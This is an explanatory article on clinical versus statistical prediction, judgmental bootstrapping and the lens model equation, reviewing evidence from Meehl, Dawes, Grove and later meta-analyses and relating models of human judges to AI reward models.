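# Clinical versus statistical prediction, judgmental bootstrapping, and what they imply for reward models

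## What do clinical prediction, statistical prediction and a model of a judge mean?

Clinical prediction and statistical prediction are two ways of turning information about a person or a case into a forecast. In clinical prediction, someone looks over the information and combines it in their head. In statistical prediction, which psychologists also call actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation, a table or a simple count combines the information the same way for every case. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the choice between them a research question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, where he found that the rule nearly always forecast at least as well as the person.

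Clinical and statistical prediction differ in how information is combined, not in what kind of information it is. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 scale for forecasting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were highly interpretive judgments about a patient's character, but the scale still counts as statistical prediction because fixed weights turned the ratings into a score. Conversely, a prediction based on numbers can be clinical. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes at length a study of Minnesota freshmen that Meehl reviewed. In that study, a clerk forecast grades by putting a test score and a high school rank into an equation. Counsellors saw the same two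 numbers, along with much else, and interviewed each student, but their forecasts were clinical because they combined the information using their own judgment.

### Three ways to rank applicants

Suppose a psychology department must choose among applicants for graduate study. Each file contains a test score, an undergraduate grade average and letters of reference, which someone has rated for strength. These are the cues, the information a person or formula can use to make a prediction. The judge is the professor who reads the files and predicts how each applicant will do. The criterion is the outcome or independent standard against which the department later checks the predictions.

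A criterion can be a human judgment. The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the ratings that University of Oregon faculty gave to students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Dawes (1979) defended these ratings in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, arguing that faculty impressions largely determine what job, if any, a graduate gets.

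It is hard for a judge to combine cues measured on different scales. In Dawes's illustration, one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that strength on one cue should make up for weakness on the other, but few know how much a test point is worth in grade points.

A formula can settle the exchange rate if the department has records of past students. It takes the form

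prediction = a + w₁ × test score + w₂ × grades + w₃ × references,

and regression, the standard statistical method for fitting such sums, finds the weights that make the predictions correlate as highly as possible with the criterion. Dawes calls a weighted sum of this kind a proper linear model. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights come from somewhere else: they may be equal, random, or a matter of intuition. Dawes's best-known example predicts how happy a couple are by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love, with no fitting at all. Among 27 people at Oregon who kept count, that difference correlated .40 with their own ratings of their happiness.

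A third method, which Goldberg (1970) describes in *Man versus Model of Man*, needs no records of outcomes. The judge rates a set of cases, each described by the same numerical cues. An analyst then runs the regression as before, but with the judge's ratings in place of the criterion. The resulting weights are a model of the judge. It is an improper model, however closely it fits the ratings, because the ratings are not the criterion. Using the formula in place of the judge is called judgmental bootstrapping. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Dawes coined the term from the idea that forecasters could lift themselves by their own bootstraps. It is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called the bootstrap.

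A lecture page from the University of Pennsylvania compares the three predictors in a teaching example. The task is to predict the final grades of six students from two earlier marks, P and M.

| Student | P | M | Final grade | Formula fitted to final grades | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 91.6 | 91 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 91 | 88.3 | 84 | 84.9 |
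| 3 | 70 | 90 | 84 | 85.0 | 79 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 70.7 | 70 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 46 | 46.0 | 50 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 80 | 71 | 71.3 | 66 | 65.2 |

The formula fitted to the final grades is .71 × M + .33 × P − 2.3, so M counts for about twice as much as P. The formula fitted to the judge is .50 × M + .49 × P + 0.76, which gives the two marks nearly equal weight. Student 6 has a low P, a high M and a final grade of 71. The judge predicts 66, and the model of the judge predicts 65.2 because it reproduces the judge's overweighting of P. With only six cases and two weights to fit, the close agreement in the table is no evidence of how such formulas perform on new students.

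### Validity

Validity is the correlation between a set of predictions and the criterion. A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the criterion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. The Pennsylvania page has an example with five cases, in which the correct answers are 71, 77, 79, 83 and 89 and a judge's answers are 69, 79, 80, 85 and 87. The calculation first converts each number to its distance from the average of its own set, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The lowest correct answer becomes −1.31, and the judge's answer for the same case becomes −1.57. Their product is 2.06, and the products for all five cases add up to 3.82. Dividing this sum by four, one less than the number of cases, gives a validity of .956.

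Real validities in this field are far lower. At Oregon, the admissions committee's average rating correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, but Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison, so the figure is imprecise. A proper linear model based on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college reached .38 when checked on students whose data had not been used to set its weights. When Dawes presented such results to a dean, the dean said "Twice nothing is nothing" about the difference between .4 and .2.

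The usefulness of a given validity, *r*, depends on the decision. If predictions and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the predictor puts two randomly chosen applicants in the right order is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Under the same assumption, if a department admits only its top-ranked tenth, their outcomes will on average be 1.755 × *r* standard deviations above the mean for all applicants.

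| Validity | Share of the variance in outcomes | Pairs in the right order | Average outcome of the top-ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 4% | 56% | 0.35 standard deviations above the mean |
| .4 | 16% | 63% | 0.70 above |
| .6 | 36% | 70% | 1.05 above |

Tossing a coin would order half of the pairs correctly, so even a validity of .6 leaves many mistakes about individuals. Raising validity from .2 to .4 doubles what the department as a whole gains by selecting. Dawes told the dean that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had reason to assume the remaining 84% was predictable at all. The Oregon correlations also come only from admitted students, so they may not hold for the whole pool of applicants.

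Some critics objected to using correlation to measure accuracy because it ignores how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most such decisions are comparative, as when a school with a fixed number of places needs a good ranking to choose the best applicants. But correlation also ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a judge who marks every applicant ten points too low has the same validity as one who marks them all correctly.

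### Noise and shared error

Mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and the truth, reflects the level of the predictions as well as their ranking. Suppose four professors predict marks of 74, 78, 82 and 86 for an applicant who will eventually earn 70. Their errors are 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the mean squared error is (16 + 64 + 144 + 256)/4 = 120.

This quantity splits into two parts. Each error is the sum of the average error, here 10, and the distance of that professor's prediction from the professors' average of 80, here −6, −2, 2 and 6. Squaring and averaging these sums gives the square of the average error, plus the average squared distance, plus a cross term that vanishes because the distances add up to zero. Hence

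mean squared error = bias² + noise variance,

or in this case 120 = 100 + 20. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Evan Nesterak interviewed about his book on the subject in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, called the equation completely trivial and yet extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Shared error is a mistake that judges make in the same direction, like the ten points by which the four professors overrate the applicant. If the department replaces them with a composite judge, meaning the average of their judgments, its prediction is 80 and its squared error 100. Averaging has removed the noise and left the shared error whole. (With only a few judges some noise survives in their average. If their individual deviations are independent, the variance of that remainder shrinks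 in proportion to the number of judges.)

Errors that judges share can raise some predictions and lower others. If all four professors are too impressed by warm letters, they will overrate applicants who have them and underrate those who do not. These mistakes may cancel across the whole pool, leaving the average prediction about right, but they will still make the ranking less accurate.

Noise has two sources that call for different remedies, and one is variation within a person. Goldberg wrote that the clinician "has his days": boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction make a judge rate the same file differently on different occasions. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues per person, then rate the same profiles again several days later. The judges' reliabilities were .876 and .836, where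 1 would mean that a judge's two sets of ratings agreed perfectly.

A related measure, consistency (Rs), is the correlation between a judge's ratings and the predictions of the linear rule fitted to them. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) connect it closely with what Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise. The two differ slightly, because even a judge who follows a steady rule will have an Rs below 1 if that rule is not a weighted sum.

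The other source is variation between people. One professor may be stricter than another, or may trust test scores where a colleague trusts letters. Even if each is consistent, they will still disagree. Kahneman was mainly interested in this kind of noise. He told Nesterak about an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, when the actual figure was about 55%. A formula fitted to one professor smooths out that professor's day-to-day variation but keeps the professor's weights. Averaging several professors' judgments reduces both kinds of variation.

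An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same cases to several people, or to the same person twice, and seeing how much the judgments differ. This test misses shared error, because people who all make the same mistake agree with each other. Detecting shared error requires comparing the judgments with a criterion.

### From corn judges to paramorphic models

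The oldest known model of a judge already had this problem. In the United States before the First World War, experts inspected ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. A researcher named Hughes had them rate 500 ears and published the results in 1917. Henry Wallace, later Franklin Roosevelt's vice-president, used these data in a 1923 article on what is in the corn judge's mind. By Armstrong's account, the experts agreed substantially with one another, and a formula fitted to a typical expert followed the experts' ratings closely. The formula's correlation with the actual yield was small, and its weights indicated that this was because the experts cared too much about the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so his data cannot be used to determine whether the formula beat them.

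Interest in such formulas revived in the 1950s, when Meehl's question made psychologists curious about how clinicians use their information. Hoffman's 1960 paper became the standard account of what a fitted formula can and cannot show. A weighted sum of the nine cues predicted essentially all of the variation that one of the two judges of intelligence could reproduce on a second occasion, but left 17.7% unexplained for the other.

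Hoffman warned that even if a weighted sum of cues predicts a judge's ratings well, this doesn't show that the judge is adding up weighted cues. Different formulas can give identical answers. For positive numbers, X + Y always equals the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, so no set of ratings could show which one a person was computing. Hoffman took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite is called a paramorph of aragonite because the two have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a paramorphic model reproduces a judge's output without showing how the judge arrived at it.

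One of Hoffman's cases was a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for overall patterns, read certain scores in pairs and paid attention mainly to extremes. Hoffman built a formula with those features, and its predictions correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the scores reached .91. A simple formula could therefore approximate his ratings without containing any of the patterns he described. Hoffman stressed that this was a single judge, and the result does not prove that the psychologist was mistaken about his own thinking.

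A model of a judge is most appealing in practice where no criterion exists. Goldberg's example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only irregularly learns what happened to the callers. Dawes's was an admissions committee that hopes to predict "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and which can't be observed until some twenty years after the students finish. In AI development, a reward model is a neural network trained to score AI outputs, using the choices of labellers, people who say which of two outputs is better. Developers then use its scores to train another model. Like a model of a judge, a reward model learns from people's judgments of quality rather than from an independent measure.

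## How often does a formula predict better than an expert?

When researchers compare a formula with experts on the same cases, the formula predicts clearly better in a little under half of the studies, the two do about equally well in a similar share, and the experts do better in about one study in seventeen. Grove and Meehl found these proportions in 1996 across 136 studies. Meehl had found much the same pattern in 1954 in only about 20 studies.

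### Meehl's rules and the early studies

Meehl's book set ground rules for a fair comparison. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) says the two most important are that the person and the formula should use exactly the same data and that the formula should not benefit from overfitting. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 *Science* article by the same three authors, had already made these the conditions of a fair test.

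Overfitting happens when a regression chooses weights that suit the accidents of the cases in front of it. The formula then looks more accurate on those cases than it will be on new ones. If a regression uses k cues and n cases, cues with no relation to the criterion will still appear to explain a share of its variance equal to about k/(n − 1). The Wherry-Lord correction takes this share out:

corrected R² = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1)),

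where R is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the criterion in the original sample. With six cues and 35 people, the chance share is 6/34, or .18, so a reported correlation of .50 shrinks to about .30. Researchers can also test the formula on fresh cases, fix the weights in advance, or use so large a sample that the weights are stable.

Many studies break the rule that the clinician and the formula must have the same data, and the difference nearly always favors the clinician. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. This complicates the comparison only when the clinician predicts better, because the extra information may explain the result, and a formula that included it might have done as well. Neither Grove and Meehl nor Dawes and colleagues found a study in which the formula had all of the clinician's information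 and more.

In the oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 factors experts considered favourable or unfavourable for each offender, including the type of crime, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences. Burgess did not fit any weights, so there was little risk of overfitting. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

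In the 1943 study of Minnesota freshmen, the counsellors had information that the equation did not use, including an earlier interviewer's notes, personality and interest inventories, further aptitude tests and an eight-page form that the student had filled in. For women the two methods nearly tied, with validities of .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors. For men, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reports validities of .45 for the equation and .35 for the counsellors, which correspond to 20% and 12% of the variance.

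The widest gap came from the 1941 electroshock scale. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff's figure is probably too high, because a staff meeting also judged how the patients had responded to treatment, and some of those present likely knew the earlier forecasts.

In each of the 20 or so studies available in 1954, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl had scored one of them, by Hovey and Stauffacher, as a win for the clinicians, but it should have counted as a tie because its significance tests were inflated. His book alarmed clinicians and prompted many new comparisons. Over the next decade and a half, the formula was significantly better in around three fifths of these, and the two methods were about equal in the rest. Psychologists who favoured formulas counted the ties in favour of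 the formula because it usually costs less. That makes sense for an organisation choosing a method, but a tie is not evidence that the formula is more accurate.

### What the meta-analyses found

Grove tried to collect every English-language study since the 1920s that had compared clinical and statistical predictions of human behaviour or health. The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons. The judges ranged from people with little education to medical specialists, and the formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single variable to complex pattern-recognition programs. Grove left out studies in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula had to predict them all.

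Some studies reported correlations and others the percentage of correct predictions, so Grove converted the results to a common scale and took the median difference within each study. He treated a difference of .1 as decisive. That corresponds to 60% correct for the formula against 50% for the clinician, or to validities of .57 and .50. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a different one probably wouldn't change the conclusion much, because if the two methods were equally accurate, the 72 decisive studies should have split roughly evenly.

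The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or a profession. This disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians could usefully specialise. They attributed the exceptions to sampling error and to the clinicians' extra information. The tally doesn't rule out that clinicians predict better in a few settings, but nobody had identified such a setting and replicated the result.

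In the full analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies in mental health and counselling. According to Palo Alto University's summary, statistical prediction was 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour.

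Kuncel and colleagues looked only at hiring and admissions, where they found 17 studies with 25 separate samples. In every sample the experts had roughly the same information as the formula, or more. The average validities were as follows.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
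| College or graduate grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | .47 | .46 |

Before any correction for overfitting, the formula predicted better than the experts in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students whose later achievement correlated .74 with faculty ratings and .54 with the formula. Under the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on any of them. Some samples were also very small, and the expert figure in the last row comes from only 161 students. The difference is large for job performance, the outcome that matters most to employers. For an employer who hires three applicants in ten, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that combining the information by judgment instead of by formula reduces the selection procedure's improvement in the rate of good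 hires by about a quarter.

Until recently, the evidence that formulas predict crime better than experts was weaker than its reputation. In a 2021 review of earlier reviews, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues pointed out that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgments. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89% had serious flaws in their methods, and many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for a professional's prediction. A judge may refuse bail, for example, for reasons other than the risk of a new offence. In 2025, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a preregistered meta-analysis of direct comparisons, provided much better evidence for the old conclusion. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly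 better than unstructured judgment did.

### Broken legs and overriding the formula

A formula can use only the cues that someone has put into it. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a probability of .90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick to the equation's prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to have a weight for them, but we don't need any records to know that he is now unlikely to go.

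Meehl's broken-leg example doesn't show how often experts have equally good reasons to depart from a formula. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a judge reverses 20 of its predictions, choosing them no better than at random. On average, the judge will turn 14 correct predictions into mistakes and 6 mistakes into correct predictions, leaving 62 correct. The judge will improve on the formula only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong.

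Researchers have given experts a formula's output to see whether they could improve on it. In 1968 Goldberg gave clinicians a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality test profiles, and their judgments were less valid than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen ran a similar experiment in 1986 using baseball's Most Valuable Player award. They told participants, truthfully, that among candidates who were not pitchers, the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer than 14 whether they knew a lot about baseball or little, and the knowledgeable ones did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

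In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions to the formula, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. But in 1993 Dawes and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tested letting clinicians override it in only a few settings. The experiments also contained few real broken legs (facts that justify overriding the formula), so they provide little evidence of how well experts would recognise one.

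Some clinicians object that comparing the two methods is needless because they use both. Grove and Meehl agree that researchers can get ideas from either, but point out that a hospital or parole board must still combine the facts about a particular person in some way. If the formula and the clinician disagree about a case, someone has to decide which to follow. One option is to average them. Blattberg and Hoch studied business forecasts in 1990 and recommended a mixture of "50% model and 50% manager", in a setting where the managers had information that the models lacked. Averaging differs from overriding the formula because the weights are the same for every case. In that sense, it is a statistical method that uses the manager's opinion as an input.

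### Objections to the research

Dawes sorted the resistance to formulas into technical, psychological and ethical objections. A common technical objection is that experts in these studies lacked the information they normally use. This may be fair where the experts saw only profiles on paper, but many experts had more information than the formula used. In the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews.

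Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania that shows how little an interview can add. The interviewers had reports from prison staff and a case analyst, talked to each prisoner and rated the risk of future crime. The parole board followed their recommendations in all but one of 743 cases. None of their ratings correlated more than .06 with what happened in the following year. A formula using the type of offence and the numbers of convictions and prison rule violations reached .22.

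The complaint has more force in medicine. In one study of intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system that combines measurements of a patient's condition. The specialist may have noticed things at the bedside that the system had no way to record. The next version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgments at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. Experts can thus provide valuable information even when they combine it poorly. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, Einhorn asked pathologists to rate biopsy slides on nine features and to give an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the nine separate ratings had a modest but significant relation to survival.

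Critics have also suspected that researchers tested the wrong experts, and that better ones would have beaten the formula. Grove and Meehl found that clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula. In a 1976 study, loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right about 74% of the time, while a statistical method was right 82% of the time. These results are mostly averages, so they don't rule out an occasional brilliant judge. But an organisation needs records of predictions and outcomes to identify such a judge, and it can usually use the outcomes to fit a formula too.

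The dean who told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing" was raising a third objection, that both methods predict badly. They often do. The Pennsylvania parole formula explained only about 5% of the variance in outcomes, too little to justify confidence about any one prisoner. Dawes and colleagues explain that many influences on such outcomes are unknown at the time or have not happened yet, such as which old friends a parolee runs into during the first days of freedom. Clinicians cannot foresee these either. Low validity is a reason to be modest about all such predictions, and perhaps to rely on them less, but it is not a reason to prefer the less accurate method.

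A related worry is that jobs and circumstances change, and that a person can adapt while an equation cannot. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of performance in jobs such as management have stayed much the same for decades. They add that a weighted sum can still predict well when the right weights change considerably, provided that no cue's relation to performance reverses. These replies are more reassuring for hiring than for fields where the relation between cues and outcomes can change quickly.

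The ethical objection is that a formula treats people as numbers. The psychology department at Oregon faced this objection when it began to screen applicants by formula. Dawes had found that a cut-off on the formula's score could remove 55% of the applicants the admissions committee rejected without removing any it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included some below it who seemed to have special strengths. The committee did not notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a particular strength, someone above it had a comparable one.

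Goldberg later told prospective applicants what the formula was, which scores made applying pointless, and what their chances were if they scored higher. Some people called this dehumanising, but the psychologists thought it more honest than taking a $25 fee from people who could not get in. Dawes and colleagues make a good case for openness, since few committees could tell applicants in advance how they would weigh a file. However, the test with the hidden applicants showed that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but not that the committee was right about who would do well.

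### Why people distrust formulas

Sixty-six years after Burgess's study, most professionals still combined information in their heads, according to Grove and Meehl. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey investigated one possible reason in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, participants and a statistical model used the same admissions data to forecast how well business students would do. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, they saw the results of the model's forecasts, of human forecasts, of both, or of neither.

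Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. After watching both make mistakes, they lost confidence in the model faster than in the person. A good track record may therefore not be enough to persuade people to use a model, because a track record in an uncertain field always includes errors. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a little. Allowing small adjustments may therefore be a reasonable way to get people to use the formula, as long as the limit is tight enough to prevent most of the harm that free overriding does.

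### Contests between AI systems and experts

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, caution that Grove's results concern medical and psychological decisions and may not apply to things like the weather or stock prices. Recent contests between experts and AI systems cover some of these other areas, but the systems are far more complex than a weighted sum. Some contests measure what would happen if the system replaced the expert, and others measure what happens when the expert uses it.

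Hurricane forecasting tests whether a model can replace experts who have the advantage of seeing its predictions. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and AFP reported in November 2026, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. Its forecasters can consult that model and others before issuing the official forecast. But the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, that DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and had predicted their strength about as well. These figures cover only part of one season, through September 6. As in the experiments on overriding, people who could consult a good model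 did worse than the model alone, in this case on storm paths.

Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, compares bots with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported that a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring of 2026, and 20 points a year before that. This comparison tests replacing the expert, but it doesn't follow Meehl's rules, because the professionals and the bots each gather their own information. A bot might match a professional by finding more facts rather than by weighing them better.

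The bots also don't fit neatly into the distinction between clinical and mechanical prediction. Grove and Meehl counted a computer program's predictions as mechanical only if its output was precisely reproducible, but a bot built on a language model may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Like a human judge, it can be noisy, though averaging ten bots removes some of the noise.

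The Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each set of images, or to screening in which radiologists had help from an AI system. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

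The trial randomised real patients, so it is stronger evidence about practice than most of the studies in Grove's collection. The AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images, but the radiologists still decided whom to call back. No group of women had their images read by the AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists' decisions were better than the system's own would have been or, as in the baseball experiment, worse.

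## How can a model of a judge be more accurate than the judge?

An analyst fits a model of a judge to the judge's ratings alone, so the model contains no information about outcomes that the judge lacked. It can still predict better because it applies the judge's usual weights the same way to every case, while the judge applies them inconsistently. But the model also leaves out any judgment that goes beyond adding up weighted cues, which makes it less accurate if some of that judgment is valid. The model predicts better than the judge when it gains more accuracy from consistency than it loses by leaving out the judge's extra knowledge.

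### What a fitted formula keeps and what it drops

Suppose a professor rates four applicants using two cues, a test score and a grade average, each of which is either high or low.

| Applicant | Test score | Grades | Professor's rating | Fitted formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | high | 82 | 80 | +2 |
| B | high | low | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| C | low | high | 66 | 68 | −2 |
| D | low | low | 62 | 60 | +2 |

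The formula starts at 70, adds 6 points for a high test score or subtracts 6 for a low one, and adds 4 points for high grades or subtracts 4 for low ones. No other weighted sum of the two cues comes closer to the professor's ratings.

The differences in the last column may be slips. Perhaps the professor always means to give 6 points for the test and 4 for grades, but was in a good mood when reading files A and D and tired when reading B and C. In that case the formula gives the ratings the professor intended. If the professor's weights have some validity, the formula will on average predict better than the ratings do.

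But the differences may also come from a policy. Perhaps the professor adds 2 points when an applicant's test score and grades agree, and subtracts 2 when they conflict. If applicants with conflicting records do turn out worse than a weighted sum predicts, the formula loses useful information that the professor had. The regression drops both slips and policies like this one because a weighted sum can't represent either. One set of ratings can't show which explanation is right, but if the professor rated the same files again, differences caused by a policy would recur, while slips would change.

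Slips rarely balance out as neatly as they do here, but over many cases they have little effect on the relative size of the weights. Dawes (1972) explained why in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to the cues, they weaken every cue's correlation with the ratings by the same proportion and leave the correlations among the cues unchanged. On average, the regression therefore shrinks all the standardised weights by the same factor, which doesn't change how the formula ranks the cases. The errors do make the estimated weights less precise, so an analyst needs more ratings from a noisy judge than from a steady one.

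A model of a judge removes only errors that are unrelated to the cues. A headache, or an unusually strong file just before this one, affects an applicant's rating whatever that applicant's own scores are. But if the professor is too impressed by warm letters, the regression also gives letters too much weight. In 1971 Dawes described the judges whom a model can improve on as "following valid principles but following them poorly". He later doubted that this was the whole explanation, because formulas with random weights also did well.

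Rorer's *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a revised version of a 1971 talk, tested how well a regression recovers a judge's rule from noisy ratings. The judge was a computer, so the rule behind each set of ratings was known. Rorer programmed it with 11 rules for rating medical school applicants on three cues, which readers could take to be an admission test score, college grades and an interview rating. Each cue had four levels, so there were 64 possible applicants. Only one of the rules was a weighted sum of the cues. Rorer then added random error to the ratings until two sets made with the same rule correlated about .60, and fitted a weighted sum to one set.

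In nine of the 11 cases, the formula, fitted only to the first set of ratings, predicted the second set better than the first set did. If two equally noisy sets of ratings correlate .60 with each other, each correlates √.60, or .77, with the rule that generated them. A perfect copy of the rule would therefore correlate .77 with the second set, compared with .60 for the first set. Only one rule was a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 on the cues. The formula that Rorer fitted to that rule's noisy ratings correlated .99 with the rule and .76 with the second set.

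A formula that correlates *L* with the rule predicts the second set at about .77 × *L*, so it does better than the first set as long as *L* is above .77. A weighted sum can correlate this highly with many rules that are not weighted sums. One of Rorer's rules multiplied two of the cues together, and a weighted sum still correlated .88 with it. The two exceptions were rules that a weighted sum copies badly. One rated every applicant by their lowest score. The best weighted sum correlated .75 with this rule, and the formula fitted to the noisy ratings correlated only .58 with the second set. In the other, the first cue determined which of the remaining two cues counted. The best weighted sum correlated .71 with that rule, and the fitted formula correlated .56 with the second set.

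A weighted sum does especially badly when one cue reverses the meaning of another. Some investors treat heavy trading as a good sign in a rising stock market and a bad sign in a falling one, and no single weight for trading volume can express this. Rorer reported that he and his colleagues had looked for such reversals for more than ten years and had found good examples only among stock market indicators. In most settings psychologists have studied, a higher score on a cue points the same way whatever the other cues are, so a weighted sum is a reasonable approximation.

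Yntema and Torgerson had already found the effect in people, in an experiment published in 1961. Participants learned by feedback to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The true value was size times shape, plus shape times greyness, plus size times greyness. Goldberg reports that by the end of training, one participant's estimates correlated .84 with the true values, while a weighted sum fitted to those estimates reached .89. Removing the participant's variability improved accuracy more than using a weighted sum in place of the products reduced it.

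### The lens model equation

The lens model, which researchers took from work on perception, let them measure the gain and the loss separately. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the thing a person is trying to judge and the person's judgment of it. Kenneth Hammond applied this model to clinical judgment in 1955. He had 10 clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. According to the Brunswik Society (2025), the median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was .47.

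A correlation of .47 doesn't show why the estimates were not better. The cues may have been poor, the psychologists may have given them the wrong weights, or they may have used good weights erratically. In 1964, Hammond and two colleagues published an equation that separates these possibilities, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it in the same year:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

It compares two weighted sums of the same cues, one fitted to the criterion and the other fitted to the judge's ratings.

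| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rₐ | The judge's validity: the correlation between the ratings and the criterion |
| Rₑ | How predictable the criterion is: its correlation with the formula fitted to it |
| Rₛ | The judge's consistency: the correlation between the ratings and the formula fitted to them |
| G | The correlation between the predictions of the two formulas |
| C | The correlation between what the first formula leaves unexplained in the criterion and what the second leaves unexplained in the ratings |

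G is high if the judge's weights produce nearly the same predictions as the best weights. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) point out in *Error Parsing* that G also depends on how strongly the cues correlate with each other, so it isn't a pure measure of how good the weights are. If two cues nearly always agree, it hardly matters which one the judge weights more. C is positive if the judge knows something valid that a weighted sum of the cues can't express. In the example of the four applicants, C would be positive if applicants with conflicting records actually did worse than their weighted sums predict.

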